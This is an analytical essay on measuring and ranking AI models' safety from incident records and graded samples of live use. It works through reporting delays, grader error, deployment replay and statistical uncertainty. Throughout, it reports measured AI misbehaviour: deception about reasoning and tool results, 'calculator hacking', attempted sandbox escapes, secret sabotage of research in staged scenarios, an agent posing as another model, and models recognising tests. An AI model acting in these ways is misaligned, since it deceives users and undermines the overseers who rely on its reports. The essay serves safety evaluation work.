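A conversation can contribute to harm long before anyone recognises it. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 reported incidents involving children. In one of them, a 14-year-old formed a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot over several months and then died by suicide in February 2024. The case became widely known about eight months later, when his mother sued the company.

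Jiao and colleagues point out that a relationship like this can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety threshold. This makes the harm harder to detect and leaves the incident without a clear starting date. If a company updates its model during those months, an analyst may not be able to tell which version was responsible.

Incident databases aren't always precise enough to measure these delays. For 188 of the 1,331 incidents, the researchers' sources gave only a year, or in one case a range of years, so a harm that came to light after two months could look the same as one that took ten.

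A model released two months ago can't yet have a recorded case of a harm that takes six months to develop, so its clean record on this kind of harm is no evidence that it is safer than an older model with several cases.

### Measured delays

The delays quoted earlier from Abraham and colleagues were a mean of 170 days for driverless cars and a median of one day for recent deepfakes. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because a few very late reports raise a mean much more than a median. The mean for deepfakes is 17 days, so the mean delay for driverless cars is ten times as long.

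For driverless cars, the researchers fitted a lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. The bell curve's mean is 2.84 and its standard deviation is 2.59. The paper prints no unit beside these numbers, but days are the likeliest, since it gives the mean delay in days. The curve then gives the share of eventually reported incidents that have been reported after t days:

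**share reported = Φ((ln t − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)**

Here Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of cases below it.

| Days since the incident | Share reported |
|---|---|
| 30 | 59% |
| 60 | 69% |
| 180 | 82% |
| 365 | 88% |
| 730 | 93% |

Half of the incidents are public after about 17 days, but about one in eight is still missing after a year.

The late part of the curve is uncertain because the study had only 75 driverless-car incidents and the researchers excluded delays of more than five years. They chose a six-month window for their correction because, by their rule, 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that. The fitted curve gives only 82%. An analyst would raise a count of six-month-old incidents by about 5% using the first figure and by 22% using the second.

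### Correcting a count

The correction divides the number of recorded incidents by the share that should have arrived by now:

**corrected count = recorded incidents ÷ expected share reported**

Suppose an analyst compares one week of an old model's use from a year ago with one week of a new model's use from 60 days ago. Both weeks had the same number of conversations, and the car curve applies to both models.

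| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Days since the week in question | 60 | 365 |
| Recorded incidents | 24 | 28 |
| Expected share reported | 69% | 88% |
| Corrected count | 35 | 32 |

The new model has fewer recorded incidents but a higher corrected count, 35 to 32. That difference is small enough to be chance, so the reasonable conclusion is that the new model's apparent advantage has disappeared.

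Most rankings would use a model's whole record, which needs a larger correction. If people have used a model steadily for 60 days, some of its incidents happened two months ago and others yesterday. Averaged over those 60 days, the curve gives an expected share of incidents recorded so far of only 54%, compared with 77% for a model used steadily for a year. If the two models behaved identically, the older one would still have about 43% more recorded incidents per conversation.

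The correction estimates how many incidents will eventually be reported, which is fewer than the number that happened. Incidents that nobody ever reports have no delay to measure, so they don't affect the curve. An analyst still has to correct separately for differences in detection and reporting.

The correction is least reliable for the most recent weeks, for which few reports have arrived. In their deepfake study, Abraham and colleagues multiplied the latest month's count by up to five, so one extra report could add as many as five incidents to the estimate. They capped the multiplier to avoid implausible results, but acknowledge that the cap will leave recent counts too low if some delays are longer than their data suggest.

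This mattered little in their study, because only four of the 43 months were corrected, but the correction would apply to the entire record of a model released four months ago.

### When one curve doesn't fit both models

Which model ranks higher in the corrected comparison may depend on the choice of reporting curve. The comparison assumes that the new model's incidents become public as slowly as driverless-car incidents, with 69% public after 60 days. If more than about 76% were public by then, the new model would keep its lead. That would be quite likely if its incidents came out as fast as recent deepfake incidents, 97.7% of which were reported within four months.

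Two models can easily need different curves. A model used mostly as a coding agent will have more incidents that users notice the same day than a companion chatbot will. Companies also differ in how often they search their logs and how quickly they publish what they find.

The pattern of reporting delays can change, even for one company. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took several years to enter the public record because people discovered them in retrospect. In 2026 the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review its earlier tests, which brought several old incidents to light together. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists four Australian agencies whose websites turned up in that review.

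If OpenAI now checks its logs every week, it will catch a new model's incidents sooner than it caught earlier models' incidents. Dividing the new model's count by a share based on the old delays would overcorrect and make the new model look worse than it is. Abraham and colleagues list delays that change over time as a problem for future research.

An analyst can avoid choosing a curve by giving both models the same follow-up time. Each model's count would include only reports received within 60 days of its release. This requires knowing when each report arrived, not just when the incident happened. It also assumes that reports arrive equally fast for both models, so it doesn't correct for a company that has started to look harder. Harms that surface after 60 days are left out.

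### Records that arrive after the next model

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that the top model on its capabilities index kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. Five of the six cases in the table took longer than that to become public. On the car curve, only about half of the incidents from seven weeks of steady use would be public by the end of the seventh week. By the time a leading model has a reasonably complete record, another model will probably have overtaken it.

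People may keep using a model after it loses the lead. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, had come out the previous year. A late record is still directly useful to a business that built its software on an older model and has no plans to switch.

A model's record is weaker evidence about its successor. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take destructive actions like those of Mythos 5. In the company's simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5, but Opus 4.8 behaved worse than Opus 4.7. Judging each model by its predecessor would have underrated Mythos 5.1 and overrated Opus 4.8.

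A better use of an incident that surfaces late is to turn it into a test, as Anthropic did with its break-ins. The test then helps assess a new model even if the model that caused the incident is no longer available.

Late records are probably more useful for judging developers than for judging models, because a company's habits tend to change more slowly. The agent in the Medicare case ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, so customers can't choose or avoid it. Its behaviour is still some evidence of how closely OpenAI was supervising its training runs in June.

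Companies can also improve their controls after an incident. OpenAI says it has since added network restrictions and monitoring, and its chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). If those measures work, the June incident reflects weaker controls than the company has now.

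One way to check for improvement is to track how long each developer takes to tell the people affected. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about 26 days after discovering the problem in mid-August. This delay measures the company's openness, not its models' alignment, and can be calculated only if the company says when it first noticed the problem. A company could also make the delay look shorter by reporting a later discovery date, so an outside reviewer would have to check that date against the company's internal messages and logs.

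## Measuring behaviour in samples of live use

A developer can estimate how often its model fails by grading a random sample of its responses against a fixed rule and dividing the failures by the number graded, which serves as the exposure figure. The developer can check a response the same day, whereas any resulting harm may take six months to surface. Failures count even if no user reports them. The grader can miss failures, but the developer can measure how often it does.

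### From conversations to a failure rate

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes OpenAI's analysis of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software first removed account identifiers and other identifying details. The sample included only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data, and excluded temporary chats, business accounts, the developer interface, OpenAI's coding agent and anything with an attached file. The resulting rates therefore describe ordinary consumer chat, and may miss some of the most sensitive conversations, since people can choose a temporary chat for those.

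The grader was a language model, GPT-5 Thinking, with separate instructions for each of 20 kinds of failure. Some were forbidden content, such as hate or help with violence. Others were closer to misalignment, such as inventing the result of a web search or claiming to have finished a task. For these, the grader also read the evaluated model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

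Like an abuse detector, a grader misses some cases and raises false alarms, so the share it flags isn't the true failure rate:

**flagged share = (recall × true failure rate) + (false-alarm rate × share of good responses)**

Recall is the share of real failures that the grader catches. An analyst who knows the recall and the false-alarm rate can use the formula to calculate the true failure rate.

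### Deception by o3 and GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applies this kind of grading to deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. A monitor checked the chains of thought of two reasoning models, the earlier o3 and a near-final version of GPT-5 Thinking, in conversations representative of real traffic. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. The card doesn't report how many conversations there were, or whether both models answered the same ones.

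On an internal dataset, the monitor had a recall of 84%, and 81% of its flags were correct. The 81% figure doesn't carry over directly to real traffic. If half the dataset was deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest conversations in it. But it flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in the production-like sample, so its false-alarm rate there must have been far lower. The table assumes a recall of 84% for both models and shows results for three false-alarm rates.

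| False-alarm rate | o3's true rate | GPT-5's true rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 3.5 |
| 2% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 28 |

GPT-5 deceives less often than o3 in every row, but the figures don't show whether it does so half as often or far less. The order would be wrong only if the monitor worked much worse on GPT-5. Assuming no false alarms, it would have to catch under 37% of GPT-5's deceptions while catching 84% of o3's. That seems unlikely, because a later OpenAI test found GPT-5's reasoning easier to monitor than o3's, on average.

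The pre-release tests of the same two models gave the same order, with very different rates.

| Share of responses with deception | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with a hidden obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Production-like traffic (share flagged) | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The improvement is larger in all three tests than in the traffic sample. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks like these, rewarding it for admitting it couldn't do them. In the traffic sample, GPT-5 did worse than o3 on one kind of deception, leaving out sources that the system prompt required.

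### When the models have the same users

A company can make the comparison fairer by randomly assigning users to two models (an A/B test), so that neither gets more difficult users except by chance. OpenAI used early A/B tests to measure sycophancy, which is excessive flattery or agreement. GPT-5's main chat model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. A test on fixed prompts showed a similar fall of 64%. The close match is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so both measurements could miss the same behaviour that the score missed.

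OpenAI's grading of self-harm conversations two months later is harder to use for ranking. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the clinicians rated 630 responses to deliberately difficult conversations, not a sample of live use. OpenAI's figures from live use compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August version, and it also tested both on over 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

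| | Failures in the hard test, August → October | Fall in the test | Fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% → 3% | 94% | 80% |

The October version did better in both the test and the live sample, but the test showed a much bigger improvement in two of the three areas.

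The live figure for self-harm reflects new safeguards as well as the new model. OpenAI had begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a live sample of GPT-4o from that autumn would be missing some of its hardest cases. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable, which limits how precisely any grader can rank two good models.

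The choice of unit, such as claims or responses, can still change how models rank in a graded sample. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares factual errors on prompts that represent real use. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were wrong than GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but a larger share of its responses contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). These are mostly capability errors, but a ranking by deception could also depend on whether claims or responses are counted.

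### Four GPT-5 models in live traffic

Williams and colleagues applied one set of graders to live samples from four successive Thinking models. The table gives failures per 100,000 responses.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
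| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 has the highest rate in two of these rows and the lowest in three. Adding up the rates for all nine kinds of forbidden content the researchers compared would rank it last, but that would count a sexual story the same as help with a violent crime. The ranking also varies among the categories closest to misalignment. GPT-5.4 misstated what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2 (207 per 100,000 against 65), but asked for needless confirmation less than half as often.

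Some of the differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2's self-harm rate of 5.0, for example, represents only about ten responses in a sample of roughly 200,000.

The four models also handled different conversations. GPT-5's sample runs from August to November 2025, and GPT-5.4's covers two weeks in March 2026. The researchers tracked individual models week by week and found that rates often varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed system prompts during that time, which may explain part of this variation. A developer can reasonably rank its own models on one product when the gap is as large as the threefold one for misstated tool results, but a gap of 10% or 20% between models sampled in different periods is weak evidence that they behave differently.

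### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can give two models the same conversations by replaying old ones, a method called deployment simulation. The developer takes a real conversation with the current model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next response. Graders then estimate how often the new model will fail after release, and the developer can check that estimate against a later sample of live traffic.

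This can show whether pre-release measurements rank models in the same order as live use. The researchers compared each model with its predecessor on nine kinds of forbidden content, which gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, while OpenAI's usual test, which consists of prompts that earlier models had handled badly, did so in seven.

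The usual test was right in seven of 13 cases, about as good as tossing a coin, but three of its six misses were on extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change there, and the researchers counted that as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the usual test in seven, a smaller gap than the headline figures suggest.

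Predicting the rate itself was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were far larger. For "calculator hacking", in which the model does a sum in its browser tool while pretending to search the web, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and GPT-5.4's live rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, though it was better for categories whose rates changed a lot.

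The forecasts in the main analysis weren't made entirely before release. The team registered its predictions on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. The team says none of its members had looked at the live results by then.

At launch, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate did not account for its other safeguards, but the rate in the live sample was higher, at 63.4 per 100,000.

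Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers calculate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model.

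### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Replaying a chat requires only text, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. This second model had access to the original run, a copy of the code from the time of that run, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

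The researchers then used a separate model to tell real runs from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Before releasing GPT-5.5 internally, OpenAI used it to replay about 120,000 runs in which staff had worked with a GPT-5.4 coding agent. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned in most categories. As a check, the company also replayed the runs with GPT-5.4 and got rates "just about, within error bars" of those in the original runs. The comparison is fairly strong because both agents had the same users, code and tasks. The results may not hold for customers whose work differs from that of OpenAI's engineers.

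After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. It also turned the failures into tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Tests built from real failures may therefore predict live behaviour better than invented ones, at least for failures of the same kind.

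### Why a test rate isn't a deployment rate

The 1.5% rate of attempted sandbox escapes for Claude Opus 5.5 looks like the percentages above, but it covers only test runs in which the model had no other way to solve its task. To turn it into a deployment rate, an analyst would need to know how often that happens in real work:

**live rate = share of live tasks in which the situation arises × failure rate in that situation**

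The live rate would be 1.5 attempts per 100,000 tasks if one task in 1,000 left the model stuck in this way, and 75 if one in 20 did. Both figures are correct only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. The share of tasks that leave a model stuck depends on the model as well as its customers, because a more capable model gets stuck less often. Two models with the same 1.5% rate in the test could therefore have quite different escape rates in use.

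The wording of a test can affect the result as much as the choice of model. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, in a test about falsifying logs, GPT-5 acted deceptively in 3.4% of runs when the prompt stated its goal mildly and in 21% when the prompt said that nothing but the goal mattered.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed each model in an invented AI laboratory whose research it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20, and ten other models never did in a combined 200 runs. Chance can't explain a gap that wide. But the researchers had developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different scenario might have led another model to sabotage the work. They write that 20 runs are "not enough to rank models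 by rate".

Models can also recognise most tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated by replay. Replayed conversations therefore largely avoid this problem.

Random samples of live use can miss rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Developers can grade more of the conversations where trouble is likely, as long as they weight the results afterwards. OpenAI's LASER method uses classifiers to find such conversations. If a classifier marks 1% of traffic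 as risky, the failure rate in that traffic should get 1% of the weight in the final estimate, however many of the graded conversations came from it.

Grading single responses also misses harms that build up over many messages. Some harms have little to do with the model. In the incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues examined, the failures that most often accompanied harm were in deployment, governance and misuse, not in the model.

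### Comparing companies on public conversations

AI companies can't share their users' private conversations with each other. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

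Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI first checked whether models rank the same on WildChat as in live use. They replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with five OpenAI models and ranked the models on each kind of failure, once by the WildChat rate and once by the live rate. Across 18 kinds of failure, the average rank correlation was 0.57, which is roughly what you would get if the first and third of five models swapped places. WildChat gives some information about the live order, but not enough to tell which of two similar models is better. In a related test, Williams and colleagues found that WildChat data correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

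It did worst on failures linked to agents and tools. About two thirds of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

The researchers then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each response was misaligned in any way, without being given a list of rules. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging difficult situations. The two rankings of those models were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.973.

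This is much higher than the 0.57 between WildChat and live use, but it doesn't make the ranking more trustworthy, because two tests can agree with each other while both differ from live behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring general quality, including ordinary problems such as made-up facts. Newer models also tended to do better on both, which alone would produce a good deal of agreement. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also from OpenAI, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

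### What a fair comparison would need

An independent ranking would first need a common set of rules, because companies disagree about what their models may say. Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's categories for this reason when they compared companies. A single unclear rule can make a model look much worse. On the hard hate prompts in the GPT-5.5 system card, the failure rate rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the increase to requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows.

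The same graders should mark every company's responses with the model's name hidden, and people should check a sample from each company separately. Graders should also have equal access to each model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the grader, the average error for misalignment on WildChat rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference could be chance. If one company supplied its models' reasoning and another withheld it, the grader might find more deception in the first company's models only because it had more text to examine.

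The models would also need to be compared on similar tasks. Replaying the same conversations to every model does this, but the earlier replies in each conversation come from one company's model, and a ChatGPT conversation may suit OpenAI's models better than Google's. To reduce this bias, the organiser could use equal numbers of conversations from each company. With live samples, an analyst would have to reweight each company's results to the same mix of uses and allow for differences in how hard the requests were.

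An outside auditor should draw the samples, because otherwise a company could leave out its worst products. To protect privacy, the auditor could run the graders on the company's machines and take away only the totals, plus a few conversations from consenting users for checking. Even a perfect grader would need nearly 800,000 responses from each model to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 10 per 100,000 from a rate of 15. That is slightly more than OpenAI's whole live sample for GPT-5.4.

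## Calculating a ranking and its uncertainty

Few developers publish graded samples of live use, so an analyst ranking several companies' models usually has to work from recorded incidents. Suppose Model A has 30 recorded misalignment incidents in 600 million conversations and Model B has 12 in 120 million. The analyst has already corrected both counts for reporting delay, and conversations are a suitable denominator for this kind of incident.

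**rate ratio = (12 ÷ 120 million) ÷ (30 ÷ 600 million) = 2**

B has one incident per 10 million conversations and A has one per 20 million, so B looks twice as bad.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Incident counts vary by chance, and small counts vary more relative to their size. The usual method is to take the logarithm of the ratio, because this puts ratios of 2 and one half equally far from "no difference".

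**standard error of the log ratio = √(1/30 + 1/12) = 0.34**

To get a 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.34), or about 1.95, which gives a range of 1.02 to 3.9. Because this interval just excludes 1, many analysts would call the difference statistically significant and rank A above B.

That would be hasty, because the calculation assumes that the log ratio follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true for a count as low as 12. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes a similar objection to several well-known estimates of how far driverless cars must drive to prove their safety.

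An exact method doesn't need the bell-curve approximation. B had a sixth of all the conversations, so if the models were equally safe, each of the 42 incidents would have a one-in-six chance of being B's. B would have seven incidents on average, and 12 or more about 3.8% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the ratio of incident rates runs from 0.93 to 4.0, which includes 1. Waymo uses exact intervals of this kind for its crash rates.

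Most of the uncertainty comes from B, whose term, 1/12, is about 70% of the sum under the square root. Even if the analyst knew A's rate exactly, the first interval would only narrow to between 1.1 and 3.5.

### When several records have one cause

Both methods assume that incident counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that have many opportunities to happen, a small chance each time and no influence on one another. A count that averages 12 then typically varies by about √12, or 3.5.

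Agents that act together break this assumption. If one agent finds a way round a restriction and others copy it, a single failure can produce many records. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

Suppose eight of B's 12 records come from one such event. B then has five separate events, or one per 24 million conversations. If A's 30 incidents are all separate, the ratio falls to 0.83 and A ranks worse than B. The new interval, roughly 0.3 to 2.1, is too wide to support that order either.

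The analyst could instead keep all 12 incidents and allow for the clustering. The variance of B's count is then about the sum of the squared cluster sizes, (4 × 1²) + 8² = 68, instead of 12. The ratio is still 2, but its interval now runs from 0.5 to 8, because B's 12 incidents provide about as much information as two independent ones.

Counting separate events better measures how often a model goes wrong, while counting individual incidents better reflects how much trouble it causes. The analyst should choose between the two counts before seeing which model each favours.

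One record can also cover many incidents. Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate the number of harms behind each database entry on self-harm. The estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two general stories about chatbots accounted for almost all of the increase.

### A model with no incidents

Suppose Model C has no recorded incidents in 30 million conversations. If its true rate is r and it has had n conversations, the chance of seeing no incidents is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, which gives the "rule of three":

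**95% upper limit on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

C's upper limit is one incident per 10 million conversations, the same as B's observed rate. C could therefore have as high an incident rate as B, even though it has no recorded incidents. It would need 60 million conversations without an incident to bring the limit down to A's observed rate.

The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed and recorded any incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, advises checking how thoroughly anyone looked for adverse effects before trusting a count of zero. If only a tenth of C's incidents would have been recorded, its 30 million conversations count as only 3 million, and the limit rises to one per million.

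A new model with little use will always have a high upper limit, so a high limit isn't evidence of bad behaviour. Ranking models by their upper limits would put the newest near the bottom. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes a similar problem in medicine, where the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is if no trial participant had it.

### How much use a ranking needs

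The number of incidents needed to tell two models apart depends mostly on how much the models differ. The table gives the number at which an analyst would have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a statistically significant difference. It assumes equal exposure, separate events and equal recording.

| True ratio of the rates | Incidents, better model | Incidents, worse model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 49 |
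| 1.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 1.2 | 430 | 520 |
| 1.1 | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Observing 80 incidents at A's rate would take 1.6 billion conversations. The invented comparison has far less data, and its power is only about 53% even if B's true rate is twice A's.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to safety*. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

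A fleet that did have fatal crashes would need to drive much farther. If it were truly 20% safer than human drivers, it would need about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing it, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If it were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and noted that allowing for uncertainty in it would raise these figures. Someone comparing two AI models has to estimate both rates, and so has to allow for uncertainty in both.

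RAND's "Driving to Safety" concluded that developers couldn't "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. This is right for deaths and small differences, but a large difference in a more common outcome takes much less driving to prove. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 271.3 million miles. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The upper end of a 95% interval around three is about nine, which would still be 85% fewer.

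### Errors that more data won't fix

The intervals so far account only for random variation. If B's incidents are twice as likely as A's to enter the record, perhaps because B's developer searches its logs more carefully, the two models have the same true incident rate. Collecting ten times as many incidents wouldn't reveal this difference in recording.

*Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) shows how large such an error must be to explain a difference. For the ratio of 2 to come entirely from recording, B's real incidents must be at least twice as likely as A's to enter the record, or B's harmless conversations must be at least twice as likely as A's to enter it by mistake, or both. A much smaller imbalance, just over 2%, can remove statistical significance when the interval starts at 1.02.

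The analyst may be able to set limits on the recorded shares without knowing them exactly. Partial identification uses these limits to find every answer that fits the data, instead of a single estimate.

| Assumed share of incidents recorded | Possible true ratio, B to A |
|---|---|
| A: 20–60%, B: 30–60% | 0.67 to 4 |
| A: 40–60%, B: 30–60% | 1.33 to 4 |

With the limits in the first row, either model could be worse. If A's lower limit is 40% instead of 20%, B is worse throughout the range, so an audit of A's logs could help more than another year of incident reports. These ranges don't account for chance. Combining the second range with the exact interval gives about 0.6 to 8.

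Drug-safety researchers sometimes use a cruder allowance. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating a calculation with the number of cases multiplied by up to 10, in case doctors have reported only some of them. This works when the number is compared with a known background rate. In a ranking, either model's count could be too low, and multiplying one count at a time by up to 10 turns a ratio of 2 into anything from 0.2 to 20.

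### Differences in use that nobody measured

B's users may also give it harder or riskier work. A feature of use that differs between models and affects how often incidents happen is called a confounder. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derive the largest error that an unmeasured confounder can cause:

**bounding factor = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)**

Here a is the share of B's conversations with the confounder divided by the share of A's, and b is the number by which the confounder multiplies the risk of an incident. If both are 2, the factor is 1.33 and B's true rate is at least 2 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5 times A's.

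The E-value is the size that a and b must both reach, if they are equal, to explain the whole difference:

**E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1)) = 2 + √2 = 3.4**

If a confounder raises risk by more than a factor of 3.4, it can explain away a result with an E-value of 3.4 even when it differs by less than that between the models. In an earlier example, Model A had 50 times as many incidents per use in agent work as in chat. If two identical models had those rates, and agent work made up 10% of the first model's use and 22% of the second's, the second would have twice the overall incident rate, although its share of agent work would be only 2.2 times as large.

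The title's "without assumptions" means that the formula holds for any confounder, but the analyst still has to judge which values of a and b are plausible. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives another formula, by Sjölander, that uses only the observed data. For A and B, it allows any true ratio from about one ten-millionth to 20 million, a range too wide to be useful.

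Two modest errors can together explain a ratio that neither could explain alone. For example, if B's incidents are 1.5 times as likely to enter the record and a confounder adds a factor of 1.33, the two account for the full ratio of 2. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) develops bounds for such combinations. It also covers errors in recording the exposure, which here would mean filing an incident under the wrong model. That could easily have happened when an agent running on Kimi posed as Claude Opus.

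### The probability of each order

A league table ranks one model above another without showing how strong the evidence is. Analysts can show this by reporting the probability that each order is correct. For example, if the analyst had no prior view about which model was worse, a log ratio of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.34 gives a 98% probability that B has the higher rate.

That figure accounts only for chance. The analyst can also account for unequal recording by treating the ratio between the shares of each model's incidents that get recorded as uncertain. In the table, "a factor of 2" means the analyst is 95% sure that neither model's recorded share is more than twice the other's.

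| What the analyst allows for | B's 12 incidents are separate | B has five events |
|---|---|---|
| Chance only | 98% | 35% |
| Chance, and recording within a factor of 2 | 92% | 38% |
| Chance, and recording within a factor of 3 | 85% | 40% |

Each percentage is the probability that B's true rate is higher than A's. If the analyst accepts a factor of 2 and thinks the eight suspicious records are as likely to share a cause as not, the probability is the average of 92% and 38%, or 65%.

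A tiny difference may not matter to anyone choosing a model. Mengesha and colleagues treat changes of less than about 5% as flat when they classify trends. For comparing models, the analyst might use a wider band of 25%:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| B's rate is at least 25% higher than A's | 54% |
| The rates are within 25% of each other | 21% |
| A's rate is at least 25% higher than B's | 25% |

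With more than two models, the analyst can draw a plausible rate for each one at random, rank them, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of these rankings in which a model comes first is its probability of being the best. If five models were equally safe and had similar amounts of data, each would have a probability close to 20%, although a single ranking would still place one first and another last.

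### What one severe incident adds

One incident says little about a rate, but it can refute a claim that a model never does something. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)**

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure, or at odds of 9 to 1, that a model never deceives outsiders to get malicious code accepted. Then a full log appears that shows it doing so. The chance of seeing such a log might be 50% if the claim were false, but only 0.1% if it were true, through forgery or a mix-up between models. The new odds are 9 × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.018, so the analyst's confidence falls to under 2%.

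A poorly sourced screenshot would change the analyst's confidence much less. If the chance of a misleading screenshot were 10%, the analyst would still be 64% sure of the claim. No evidence would change the mind of an analyst who started at 100%, so it's better never to start with complete certainty.

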